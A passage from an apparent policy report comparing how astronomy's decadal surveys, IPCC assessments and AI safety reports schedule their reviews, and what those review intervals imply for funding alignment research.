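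Letting existing grants finish when priorities change protects the people they fund only until those grants end. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said it typically prefers to fund a new project for one or two years, then consider renewal when there is more evidence of success. If it judged renewals against the latest list of priorities, frequent reviews would unsettle people who thought they had long-term jobs. Funders could avoid much of this by judging renewals mainly on results and using the new list mainly for new applicants. Renewals would then take up money that the table above counts as free, so each review would redirect less funding.

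A funder can also stop a grant early. AISI pays monthly in arrears and may end its funding if a team can't complete a project. Using such powers to end projects that don't fit a new list of priorities would free money sooner, but researchers would soon learn to count on only a few months of a two-year grant, and they would struggle to hire postdoctoral researchers on those terms.

### If automated research shortens projects

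AI systems that do research could change both sides of this calculation. They can already do some long engineering jobs. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

Alignment research may not speed up as much. Engineers can check a rebuilt program against the original, but many alignment priorities have no comparable reference. Someone still has to decide what counts as deception in a new setting, or whether a theory of how models generalise is any good. Ammann warns that even for software, people's ability to verify what AI agents write has not kept up with the agents' output, so checking results could become the slowest step.

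Frequent reviews become more useful when projects get shorter. If the three-year grants in the example became three-month projects, all the money would become available twice between half-yearly reviews, and a year-old list of priorities could misdirect four rounds of work. Switching would also be easier, because a laboratory can give an AI agent a new task without retraining or replacing anyone. Slow decisions about what to work on would then waste more time than slow research.

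The application process would then also need to change. If agents finished in two weeks what now takes a team six months, a 14-week wait for a funding decision would be seven times as long as the work. Funders might do better to pay for a standing team with a computing budget and let it choose new tasks every few weeks, much as ARIA's teams work in sprints. A published list of priorities would guide the team's choice of tasks more than the funders' choice of grants.

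Theory, doctoral training and building new organisations would probably keep their longer timescales for now. A funder could therefore end up with a fast-moving portfolio of measurable problems and a slower one, each needing its own review schedule. Advances in AI could make work in the slower portfolio less valuable. ARIA's machine-learning track lost most of its value within eight months of the first call because general models were improving so quickly. Before making a three-year grant, a funder should ask whether the next few models are likely to produce the same result.

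## Astronomy's ten-year surveys and their midterm reviews

American astronomers rank telescopes and other projects for government funding in decadal surveys. The National Academies, a private non-profit body that advises the US government, run these surveys. They released the first in 1964 and the seventh, Astro2020, in November 2021. The surveys came out 9, 9, 9, 10, 9 and 11 years apart.

### How astronomers produced Astro2020

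Each survey starts with a request from the federal agencies that pay for astronomy, chiefly NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy. The agencies and the Academies first negotiate written instructions, which can take a year, according to *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), the Academies' study of lessons from 11 surveys in astronomy and neighbouring fields. For Astro2020, the agencies asked for a ranked programme for 2022 to 2032 and decision rules for adapting it if budgets or discoveries differed from what the committee expected.

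In March 2018, NASA's science chief, Thomas Zurbuchen, suggested postponing the survey after another delay to the James Webb Space Telescope meant that its early results would come too late to influence the report, according to SpaceNews. Many astronomers objected. Marcia Rieke, who co-chaired an Academies committee on astronomy, argued that they already had a very good idea of what to expect from the telescope, SpaceNews reported. Zurbuchen dropped the proposal, partly because the survey also guides NSF and the Department of Energy, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Harrison, Kennicutt to Chair Astro 2020 Decadal Survey*. At the time, NASA expected to launch Webb in May 2020. It launched in December 2021, seven weeks after the survey came out, so a survey that waited for the launch might not have started until 2022.

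According to the preface to *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), the final edition of the survey, the Academies appointed two co-chairs in late 2018 and built a steering committee of 20 around them. Astronomers sent in 572 papers about science in early 2019, then 294 about projects and the state of the profession that July. Thirteen panels, with 127 members in total, divided up the papers, and at least one panel read each paper.

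Six science panels met in the second half of 2019, and each chose four important questions and one area ripe for discovery. Six programme panels then judged which proposed telescopes and other projects could best answer those questions. The remaining panel studied the profession, including its workforce and diversity.

Many of the larger projects also went through an independent evaluation of cost, risk and technical readiness. Congress has required such estimates "whenever possible" since 2008, and the Academies hired the Aerospace Corporation to make them. Its analysts use data on past projects to estimate how much cost and delay technical problems are likely to add. *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016), a midterm report that shares its main title with the 2010 survey, stresses that these evaluations are for comparing projects on an equal footing and are not detailed costings.

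The programme panels suggested promising projects but left the ranking to the steering committee. The pandemic forced the committee to replace four meetings of three to four days each with more than 20 all-day video calls. By June 2021 outside reviewers had the draft, and Harrison and Kennicutt (2021), in *Astro2020 Decadal Survey Update*, warned that the release planned for that month would be delayed. The Academies released the report on 4 November.

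### How old the evidence was

The production lag depends on which evidence one counts.

| Stage | Date | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for science papers | 11 March 2019 | 32 months |
| Deadline for project papers | 10 July 2019 | 28 months |
| Programme panels' first written reports | June 2020 | 17 months |
| Draft with outside reviewers | By 9 June 2021 | 5 months |

The lag between the last evidence of any kind and publication was probably 5 to 17 months, because the steering committee took up a few further topics itself, such as radio interference and satellite constellations. But the papers were "the primary method for community input" (Harrison and Kennicutt 2019, *NASA APAC Update*), and the last of them were 28 months old at publication. If the next survey appears ten years after this one, they will be more than 12 years old by then.

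About a year of this was due to bad luck. The original target was late October 2020, according to *Astrophysicists Gear Up for 2020 Decadal Survey*, when the project papers would have been less than 16 months old. A government shutdown delayed the start by a month, and the pandemic caused most of the remaining delay.

The delay mattered because the agencies had planned around the report. The Space Review's *Astronomy flagships, past and future* reported that NASA was already working on its fiscal 2023 budget by July 2021. Paul Hertz, who ran NASA's astrophysics division, said headquarters based its decisions on the survey's recommendations. He had funded early studies of several possible priorities, hoping to be "two steps" towards whatever the committee chose. By that October, the release dates guessed by all but two people in an office pool had passed, according to results Hertz showed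 at a meeting covered by SpaceNews.

### Why ten years suits astronomy

The most obvious reason is that the largest projects take decades. Astro2020 recommended a space telescope, now called the Habitable Worlds Observatory, to look for signs of life on about 25 planets in the zone where water could be liquid. Under its plan, NASA would spend most of the 2020s developing the technology, then pass an independent review, start building late in the decade and launch in the first half of the 2040s. *From Recommendation to Reality*, a set of slides on the project published by the National Academies, shows scientists and engineers still working on the design in 2026. One member of the steering committee described such plans to Vanderbilt University (2021) as "multidecadal and even multigenerational".

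Frequent rankings of projects this slow would mostly repeat each other. Three high priorities from the 2010 survey had still not launched when Astro2020 came out: the Roman Space Telescope (then called WFIRST), the gravitational-wave detector LISA and the X-ray telescope Athena. The Astro2020 committee could comment on them but did not rank them against new proposals. A full survey in 2015 would probably have found the same projects waiting for money. The National Academies' 2015 study predicted that the largest missions would keep their high rank from one survey to the next, but it also warned committees not to keep them there merely out of inertia.

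Astronomy funding is also concentrated in a few large projects. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NASA's astrophysics division $1.6 billion, of which $658 million (about 41%) went to three telescopes: Roman, Webb and the Habitable Worlds Observatory. Congress could stop funding any of them in its annual vote, but it would lose much of what it had already spent. If a funder's projects each last 20 years and start at even intervals, only 5% of the budget becomes available each year, whereas a ten-year survey can redirect up to half. In practice the money becomes available less evenly, because finishing one big telescope releases a large sum at once.

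The surveys also take a lot of work. In the 2015 study, the National Academies said a survey normally takes 18 to 24 months, after up to a year spent agreeing on the instructions. On a five-year cycle, astronomers would spend at least half their time preparing or conducting the next survey. Most of the people who do this work are volunteers, and the best qualified are often running the projects that the last survey recommended.

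The remaining reason is political. Astronomers settle their arguments before they ask Congress for money, and members of Congress like having a consensus to point to when special interests lobby them. One speaker at a 2012 workshop called the surveys a "sword and shield", useful for winning approval of important programmes and for protecting them when they run into trouble. According to Steven Squyres, who chaired the 2011 planetary science survey, planetary scientists rallied behind it when NASA's planetary budget faced deep cuts around the time the survey came out, and they won back some of the money.

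### Does Congress still listen?

The fiscal 2026 budget severely tested this authority. The White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% and requested $3.3 million for the Habitable Worlds Observatory. In January 2026 Congress passed a bill that cut the science budget by 1.1% and gave the observatory $150 million, according to an American Astronomical Society summary reprinted by NASA Watch (2026). By then, the newest project papers behind the recommendation were six and a half years old.

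It is hard to tell how much the survey contributed, because Congress rejected most of the proposed science cuts and might have protected the observatory anyway. The same bill withdrew support from the existing Mars Sample Return programme, which planetary scientists had endorsed in their 2003 and 2011 surveys, though it kept $110 million for future Mars missions, including some of the programme's technology. A high ranking helps a project, but it doesn't guarantee that Congress will keep funding it once it is in trouble.

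The committee's top priority for ground-based astronomy was a programme to build giant optical telescopes. The National Academies' *Committee on Astronomy and Astrophysics Concluding Session* (2026) noted that Congress directed NSF to take both American projects to the final design phase. That falls well short of funding their construction. Surveys seem to have more influence on which projects politicians protect than on total funding.

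This doesn't show that the surveys get their authority from the ten-year interval. Wide participation and a single agreed list may be what persuades Congress, and a survey every seven years could have both. But a list that changed often would protect projects less, because a project's opponents could always say that the next edition might drop it.

### What the 2016 midterm review found

Congress wanted to know whether NASA was following the ten-year plan before the decade was over. Section 301 of a 2005 law requires outside "performance assessments" of each NASA science division every five years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies*. In practice, the Academies do these as midterm reviews of the decadal surveys.

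The midterm review of the 2010 astronomy survey had a committee of 14, which worked from October 2015 to May 2016 and published its report on 15 August 2016, six years after the survey. The committee met in person four times, and one meeting included a symposium on scientific progress. The review took about ten months from start to publication, compared with about three years for Astro2020.

The committee found that some of the 2010 survey's budget forecasts were right but one was badly wrong. *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy* (Thomas, 2016) gives the comparison.

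| Agency's astronomy funding | What the 2010 survey assumed | What happened by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Substantial growth | Up about 50%, as expected |
| NASA, including Webb | Roughly flat after inflation | Flat after inflation, but delays to Webb held back other projects |
| NSF | Doubling over the decade | Flat before inflation |

Webb's rising cost and delays caused much of the disruption at NASA. WFIRST, the top-ranked large space mission, started late, and a joint LISA project with the European Space Agency did not go ahead. At NSF, the cost of running powerful new observatories was reducing the money for research grants and medium-sized projects. The survey had ranked a programme of such projects second among its ground-based priorities. The committee thought that limiting this programme was probably NSF's best choice on a flat budget, even though the survey had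 called for the opposite.

NASA had also expanded WFIRST since 2010, giving it a 2.4-metre telescope, larger infrared detectors and a coronagraph, which blocks a star's light so that astronomers can photograph its planets. The committee found these changes scientifically compelling but worried about the cost. *Mid-term Assessment of Astronomy and Astrophysics Decadal Goals* (National Academies, 2016) recommended that NASA commission an independent review before confirming the changes and, if necessary, cut the mission back.

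The committee could also respond to a discovery. In February 2016, while the committee was still working, physicists announced the first detection of gravitational waves. Six months later it recommended that NASA resume support for a space-based detector, LISA, and join the mission, which Europe was now leading. NASA rejoined, and Congress gave LISA $80.5 million for fiscal 2026. This was an unusually easy case, though, because the 2010 survey had already ranked LISA highly and the committee's instructions allowed it to restore an old priority.

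### What a midterm review can and cannot repair

Those instructions barred the National Academies committee from revisiting the survey's priorities. In the preface to its report, the committee says it discussed this restriction extensively and concluded that it could recommend changes of course as long as the relative priorities stayed the same.

The next midterm review has the same restriction. In June 2026 the Academies were still assembling the committee for it, more than four and a half years after Astro2020 came out. According to the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy*, the committee will have five tasks:

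- identify the main discoveries and changes in technology, facilities and programmes since the survey
- assess how far the agencies' programmes match its priorities
- recommend how to get the most science from those programmes
- evaluate progress on the workforce, technology and data infrastructure
- look for opportunities in international partnerships and cooperation between agencies

The committee "should not revisit or alter the scientific priorities" or the survey's recommendations about missions.

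The new terms differ slightly from those of the previous review, set out in the National Academies' *Statement of Task*. The earlier committee worked from the premise that funding was well below what the survey had assumed. The new one must judge the agencies "in the context of" their current strategic priorities and the budgets they have received so far. This might make it easier for an agency to say that it did well with what it had, even if it has moved away from the survey. The older terms also let the committee give guidance on implementation, while the new ones mention only assessing progress. That may not matter much, since the third task still includes making recommendations.

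Within these limits, a midterm committee can still do useful repairs. It can advise an agency to cut back a project that is crowding out others, change the order in which work happens or take up a foreign partner's offer. It can also prepare for the next survey and check whether the decision rules still make sense. The 2010 survey was the first in astronomy with formal instructions to consider such rules, and events overtook many of them. For example, one rule said that NASA should scale back a proposed X-ray observatory if its cost passed $2 billion, but Webb's overruns left no money to start the project at all. (The 2008 law that requires independent cost estimates also provides for conditions that could reopen a mission's priority early.)

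A committee with these powers cannot add a priority that the survey missed, remove one that no longer makes sense or provide more money. NSF's problem was largely one that such a committee could not fix, because the survey committee had chosen its programme for a budget that was supposed to double, and the budget stayed flat. A different ranking might then have served astronomers better, but the midterm committee had no power to write one.

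There is still a good case for the restriction. If 14 people could reorder a list that more than 140 had spent years agreeing on, every team that lost in the survey would lobby them. Supporters of a project halfway through construction would have to defend it again. Foreign space agencies might also hesitate to join a mission whose rank could fall after five years. The drawback is that any serious mistake in the ranking can last for a decade.

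### The yearly check

Astronomy also has a yearly review by the Astronomy and Astrophysics Advisory Committee, which Congress created in a 2002 law. The committee advises NSF, NASA and, in the version of its charge quoted in 2008, the Department of Energy. It assesses how well the agencies coordinate their programmes and how their work relates to the decadal surveys' recommendations (Astronomy and Astrophysics Advisory Committee, 2008). It sends its reports to the heads of the agencies and the chairs of committees in Congress, so legislators hear about problems without waiting for a midterm review.

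The committee still operates, after a gap in its meetings. NSF's *Astronomy and Astrophysics Advisory Committee* page lists four sets of meetings in 2024 but none between 19 November 2024 and 26 September 2025. The committee scheduled a meeting for 6 March 2026, partly to prepare its annual report, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Astronomy and Astrophysics Advisory Committee (AAAC)*. The agenda for 1 June (NSF, 2026) included choosing a new chair and an hour's discussion of the committee's past and future reports. The committee's legal charge does not let it change the survey's ranking.

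*New Worlds, New Horizons*, the 2010 survey, proposed a standing committee, independent of the agencies and their existing advisers, that would report every year, carry out the midterm review and give advice whenever a project reached a decision point. The National Academies' midterm reviewers found in 2016 that this committee had never been fully established. Several other groups had done parts of its work, but the Academies' standing committee on astronomy had no instructions to report every year. Astronomy therefore has a regular way to report that a plan is going wrong, but no equally regular way to decide how to respond.

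### Advice that expires at different speeds

The 2015 study notes that federal science budgets can swing by as much as 20% within a few years, and that a ten-year plan based on reasonable assumptions can become, in the words of the National Academies, "suboptimal, if not obsolete". It suggests keeping short-lived advice out of the surveys rather than conducting them more often. Under this approach, surveys would contain strategic rules that stay useful for years and leave tactical decisions to administrators and scientists who know the immediate situation.

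They applied the same idea to telescopes, recommending that most designs be treated as "reference missions". A reference mission shows that some affordable design could do the science, and leaves engineers free to find a better one. Recent surveys had described some missions in great detail, partly to get better cost estimates, and agencies could mistake those details for instructions.

However, the authors also found that astronomy's advisory system was poor at giving the short-term advice this division of labour requires. They suggested that the Academies' standing committees arrange short letter reports, expert meetings or workshops when agencies need a faster answer. Earth scientists had already done something similar. They began their first decadal survey in August 2004, and Congress and the agencies soon asked them for an interim report. The scientists had published one by April 2005,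 warning that the country's system of environmental satellites was "at risk of collapse". The full survey followed in 2007.

The study also considered a longer process that would split each survey into two phases, so that scientists could first agree on goals and then pause while engineers designed missions to fit. It rejected this partly because the National Academies considered a process of more than two years "impractical and unaffordable". Astro2020 then took about three years, though nobody had planned that.

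The study is weak evidence for a ten-year interval in particular. It shows that astronomers can tolerate a ten-year cycle, but it doesn't show that eight or twelve years would be worse. NASA had asked the authors to improve how the Academies run surveys, and their listed tasks did not include comparing intervals. They found no widespread dissatisfaction with the results, but they were working for the institution that produces the surveys.

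### Which of these reasons hold for alignment

Most of the alignment grants described earlier last three years or less, so project length gives researchers almost no reason to wait ten years between reviews. Funders can also change direction a few grants at a time, because no single alignment project takes nearly as large a share of its funder's budget as a space telescope takes of NASA's.

Astronomers can also use a telescope to answer questions that nobody had asked when the survey came out, an advantage that most alignment projects lack. WFIRST was already meant for several kinds of astronomy when its designers added an instrument for photographing planets, and the change did not alter its 2010 ranking. A grant to test one interpretability technique is much harder to repurpose. The nearest equivalents to telescopes in alignment are probably shared resources, such as computing clusters,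 training programmes and secure access to models, which funders could plan on a longer cycle than a list of research topics.

The political argument applies to a government programme that needs a legislature's money every year. Such a programme would benefit from a ranking that rival groups of researchers had agreed on in advance, and from keeping it stable long enough to defend. A philanthropic funder that controls its own budget would gain much less.

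The work of deliberation constrains reviews in both fields, but astronomy's process would be too slow for alignment. Suppose an alignment panel took 28 months to turn its evidence into a ranking. With the half-life of two to four years estimated earlier, between 33% and 55% of the priorities that the evidence supported at the start would be out of date by publication. Even on Astro2020's original schedule of just under 16 months, 20% to 36% would be out of date. A panel would notice some of these changes as it worked, but it would have to keep reopening questions it had already settled.

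Astronomy's midterm review is closer to the right size for alignment. Fourteen people took ten months over it, about as long as a whole Singapore Consensus cycle. But its main restriction would suit alignment badly, because a midterm committee with astronomy's terms could have reported progress on the topics in the first Singapore edition but could not have recommended funding for topics added in the second. An alignment group that wants a stable list could let its midterm reviewers add priorities but not reorder or remove existing ones.

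## IPCC assessments every five to eight years

The IPCC needs the agreement of its 195 member governments to publish a report, while the National Academies can publish a survey once their own committee and reviewers are satisfied. In each assessment cycle, hundreds of volunteer scientists write three main reports: one on physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation (limiting climate change). A shorter synthesis report then combines their findings.

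### How scientists and governments make a report

An assessment begins with scoping, when experts draft an outline of each report and governments negotiate it. Because governments agree on the questions at the start, they can't easily object years later that the scientists answered the wrong ones. But the negotiation can be hard. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said the talks on the current outlines in early 2025 "had some of the quality of an approval session", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

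Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the scientists who lead each working group choose from the nominees. In the current cycle, 52% of the mitigation report's authors come from developing countries and 59% are new to the IPCC. A broad team gives more countries a reason to trust the report, though newcomers need time to learn the job.

The authors write several drafts, which outsiders review in three rounds. Experts comment first, then experts and governments together, then governments alone, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Expert reviewers catch errors and omissions, while governments' comments also show the authors where they will meet resistance later. The fifth assessment took six years and involved over 830 authors, more than 2,000 expert reviewers and more than 30,000 papers (Earth Negotiations Bulletin,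 2014).

The literature cutoff, which comes before the final draft, is the date by which a journal must have accepted a paper for IPCC authors to cite it. For the sixth cycle's report on physical science, this was 31 January 2021. The IPCC released the report on 9 August 2021, a production lag of just over six months. This is far shorter than the 28 months for Astro2020's project papers, because IPCC authors keep adding papers as they revise. However, late papers get less scrutiny, because outside experts don't get another round to check how the authors used them.

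In the last stage, delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects, but they accept the full report without line-by-line edits. The March 2023 meeting to approve the sixth synthesis report ran two days over schedule. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia resisted a description of fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and that China tried to remove a central finding on emission cuts from the text, though it accepted the same figures in a chart.

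Line-by-line approval probably adds more authority than any other stage, even though it takes days while writing and review take years. A government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dispute it in later negotiations. In those negotiations, the reports are used mainly for the global stocktake, a review every five years of global progress under the Paris climate agreement. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, said in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the timetable dispute that IPCC authors pushed back against countries' arguments at the first stocktake and could show that national pledges fell far short.

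### Why the interval has grown

The dates in this table come from the same Carbon Brief article. The last column gives the time from the start of each cycle until governments agreed when to publish its reports.

| Assessment | Synthesis report | Time since the previous one | Time to agree a timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | August 1990 | – | 7 months |
| Second | December 1995 | 5 years 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
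| Third | September 2001 | 5 years 9 months | 1 year 1 month |
| Fourth | November 2007 | 6 years 2 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Fifth | November 2014 | 7 years | 1 year 5 months |
| Sixth | March 2023 | 8 years 4 months | 1 year 11 months |
| Seventh | Due by late 2029 | About 6 years 9 months | No agreement after 3 years 5 months |

Every completed interval was longer than the one before. IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports, but the trend began long before either. The growing amount of research is a likely cause. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025), Haiti's delegate said at a meeting in Lima in October 2025 that the number of documents to assess doubles with each cycle, and Sweden's delegate added that a longer timetable would mean more literature to cover. Long cycles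 may therefore lead to even longer ones, because more papers are published between editions.

The length of the cycle affects the age of the evidence readers use far more than the production lag does. If the next physical science report comes out in May 2028, the current one will have been in use for 81 months and its evidence will be 87 months old. The average age of the evidence over that period will be nearly four years. Halving the production lag would reduce that average by three months, while halving the cycle would reduce it by about 20.

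### Three years of argument over ten months

The seventh cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024, at a meeting in Istanbul, governments agreed to finish the synthesis report by late 2029 but could not agree on when to publish the three main reports. They failed again to agree in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa. Such decisions used to be routine. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate said in Lima that governments do not normally negotiate the timetable.

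The second global stocktake ends in November 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate summit. One group of countries wants all three reports by then, while the other wants more time, which would push at least one report into 2029. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options still under discussion in Addis Ababa.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
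|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

No report's date differs by more than ten months between the fastest and slowest options. That is small for a cycle of more than six years, but COP33 falls in the middle of that gap.

While governments argued over the timetable, scientists kept drafting with permission for one year's work at a time. In Lima, Skea called this the "worst option". Authors had volunteered without knowing when they would finish, and other researchers did not know how soon they had to publish for the IPCC to consider their papers. The arrangement worked for a while because the rival timetables had the same early steps. They diverge in 2027, so Skea warned that governments had to decide by the end of 2026 if they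 wanted all the reports in 2028.

The Addis Ababa meeting ended without a timetable or a budget for 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) of 20 October. Some countries rejected budgets that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Without an approved budget, the secretariat could not have spent money on routine work and meetings, even money it already had.

Delegates met again online and agreed a 2027 budget early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that they put off the timetable until their next meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's cheerful press release "misleading" because work would continue under very difficult conditions. On 7 December, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the online meeting described the budget as partial and quoted Skea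 calling it a "severe compromise".

By Skea's deadline, it is now too late to publish all three reports in 2028. But authors have been working to a 2028 schedule, so an agreement in Singapore might still keep part of that schedule. In March 2026 the secretariat projected that the IPCC's trust fund would run out by the end of 2028 unless contributions rose. Under the slowest option, two of the main reports and the synthesis would still be unfinished then.

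### Inclusion and the charge of deliberate delay

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya and China have all asked for more time, partly to help researchers in poorer countries contribute. These researchers face greater barriers to publishing in journals, so an early literature cutoff excludes more of their work. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argued that the proposed schedule left too little time for developing countries to do research, publish it and contribute properly. Government reviewers can also be short of time, since a small ministry may have to review one long draft straight after another, or two at once, while it prepares for other climate negotiations.

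These countries also dispute the deadline itself. India's delegate said that no IPCC rule requires its reports to be ready for a stocktake, and Saudi Arabia's said that the panel's purpose is broader than informing one.

Yet many countries with even fewer resources want the reports sooner. Small island states and the least developed countries joined many rich countries in pushing for 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Australia's delegate noted in Lima that countries with little climate science of their own rely on IPCC reports to take part in international meetings. São Tomé and Príncipe said a longer cycle would put more strain on its government. The scientists leading the work warned that volunteers might lose interest if the process dragged on, which could make the author teams less inclusive.

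Whether a 2028 schedule is rushed is also debatable. The proposed cycle would last about six and a half years. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports than the sixth, and Luxembourg noted that the pandemic had delayed the sixth.

Some observers think delay is the goal. Climate Analytics' *Battle lines drawn at IPCC plenary as timeline decision successfully delayed* (2025) makes this charge in its title, though the institute's head openly favours the earlier dates. The French government complained in 2026 of attempts to "arbitrarily slow down" publication. Lisa Schipper, who helped write the sixth assessment, called some countries' refusal to set a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science.

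The Lima negotiations give this charge some support. The scientists offered longer review periods and moved the approval of the last two reports back by one and two months. Saudi Arabia and India said this did not address their concerns and asked to finish in 2029. But their stated objection was to overlapping and back-to-back reviews, which an extra month or two would not have eliminated.

The countries asking for delay probably have different motives. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought the blocking governments had genuine concerns about equity in climate modelling. She was less convinced by their complaints about capacity, which many smaller and poorer countries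 did not share. Governments may ask for the same date because they export oil and could gain from a weaker stocktake, or because their ministries are small and need more reviewers.

The deadlock has also kept some countries from taking full part in meetings. Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026) reported that the Addis Ababa meeting overran and many smaller countries had to leave before it ended. Before the online meeting in December, more than 30 African countries warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to attend. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries took part.

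### Seven-year reports for a five-year decision

Stocktakes happen every five years and IPCC assessments take longer, so agreement on this cycle would not solve the underlying problem. India's delegate argued in Bangkok that even if the seventh assessment were ready in 2027, none of the next cycle's main reports could be ready for the 2033 stocktake.

If the IPCC published exactly every seven years and one edition came out just in time for a stocktake, the latest edition would be 5, 3, 1, 6, 4 and 2 years old at the next six stocktakes. The schedules would line up again only after 35 years, and the average age at a stocktake would be three years. A five-year cycle could provide a new report for every stocktake, but only if the IPCC chose the right starting date. If each edition came out just after a stocktake, it would be almost five years old at the next one, compared with an average of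 three years under the seven-year cycle.

The panel discussed this mismatch in 2017 and considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The task group that studied these options could not agree on one, according to Bomzan.

A report can also come out before a decision is made but too late for most of the process leading to it. Governments began collecting information for the second stocktake in November 2026. Technical discussions run from June 2027 to June 2028, and political negotiations follow until November 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science report would be ready before the technical discussions end. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, told Carbon Brief that even the 2028 dates were "already kind of late", because countries could say they had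 no time to absorb such a big report.

The effect of a late report is less clear. Varadhan (2026) writes in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that countries might have to plan their next steps without an agreed view of how far warming can be reversed. But Goldberg doubts that earlier reports would change countries' basic interests, though he thinks they would increase the pressure on governments to be ambitious.

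### Filling the gaps

The IPCC can write a special report when a question can't wait for the next full assessment. At the Paris summit in December 2015, governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC agreed in 2016 to write it and approved the finished report in October 2018, almost three years before the first main report of that cycle.

Special reports are only somewhat faster to produce than the main reports, because they go through the same kind of drafting, review and line-by-line approval. Governments agreed the outline of a special report on cities in August 2024 and plan to approve the report in March 2027, more than two and a half years later. The main reports would take a little over three years from outline to first approval. A special report covers a narrower subject, so there are fewer papers to assess, but many of the same officials have to review it. The three special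 reports in the sixth cycle helped to make that cycle the IPCC's longest yet.

Scientists working outside the IPCC's formal process can publish updates more often. Since 2023, Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and colleagues, many of them IPCC authors, have published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* every year in a scientific journal. They follow the sixth assessment's methods as closely as they can and update some of its main numbers, such as emissions and human-caused warming.

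One of these numbers is the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a temperature limit. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. In June 2025 Forster and colleagues put it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. Emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year account for a little over half of the fall, and newer data and methods account for the rest. A negotiator who took the 2021 figure and subtracted five years of emissions would have estimated about 300 billion tonnes, more than twice the updated figure.

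The yearly papers use data up to the previous December and come out around June, so their production lag is about as long as the IPCC's. But because they come out every 12 months, their evidence is on average about a year old, compared with nearly four years for the IPCC's.

They lack governments' consent. Other scientists review them for the journal, but no government nominates the authors, comments on the drafts as part of an official review or approves the wording. A country that dislikes a result can dismiss it as one study among many. Hare calls the IPCC's work "the formal science" of the Paris process and fears that, without it, less reliable sources would take its place. The indicators also cover only physical measurements, which a small team can update with a method that the IPCC has already settled. The IPCC's judgements about adaptation or climate policy would be much harder to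 update this way.

### Who controls the calendar

Under the IPCC's principles, members must make every effort to reach consensus. For the timetable, this has meant waiting until nobody objects. If each of the 195 member governments had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a timetable, all of them would accept it only 14% of the time, compared with 90% for a group of ten. Real governments object in blocs, so these figures are only an illustration.

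What happens when members disagree also matters. If IPCC members keep disagreeing, reports are eventually late, so a country that wants delay can get it by rejecting every offer. This gives it an advantage over countries that want speed. A timetable that takes effect unless members agree to change it would reverse that advantage.

Governments could give up their veto over dates and keep line-by-line approval. Approving the text makes it hard for them to disown the findings, but negotiating the month of publication brings no comparable benefit. In earlier cycles they settled the dates within two years, and the reports did not lose authority as a result. Saudi Arabia and India, however, have called for consensus on all IPCC decisions. The Netherlands objected that broadening the requirement could hamper decision-making.

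An alignment group that needed rival companies and governments to endorse its priorities would face the same risk, even if it published yearly like the International AI Safety Report, which people often compare with the IPCC. A company that expected an unwelcome recommendation could ask for more review time, and so could a small university group that needed it. The organisers could give the university group extra staff or earlier access to the drafts without delaying publication. They would also have to choose the evidence cutoff carefully, because an early one favours company laboratories that post results quickly over academics who wait for a journal.

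Organizations that publish research priorities should choose the publication date by working back from the decision the document is meant to guide. Suppose a funder opens a call for proposals every September, and a yearly priority list comes out three months after its evidence is collected. The evidence in a list published in July is five months old when the call opens, while the evidence in one published in October is 14 months old by the next call, even though both lists are yearly.

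## Yearly and faster reviews in AI safety

Governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but no government has to approve its text. The report therefore avoids the line-by-line negotiations and arguments over dates that delay the IPCC, and its second edition came out about a year after its first. The Singapore Consensus and the Shallow Review also appear roughly once a year, and neither needs government approval.

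### The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a report that world leaders mandated at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. It assesses what general-purpose AI can do, which new risks it brings and how people can manage them, but it doesn't rank research or recommend policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and a British and a Canadian institute run its secretariat.

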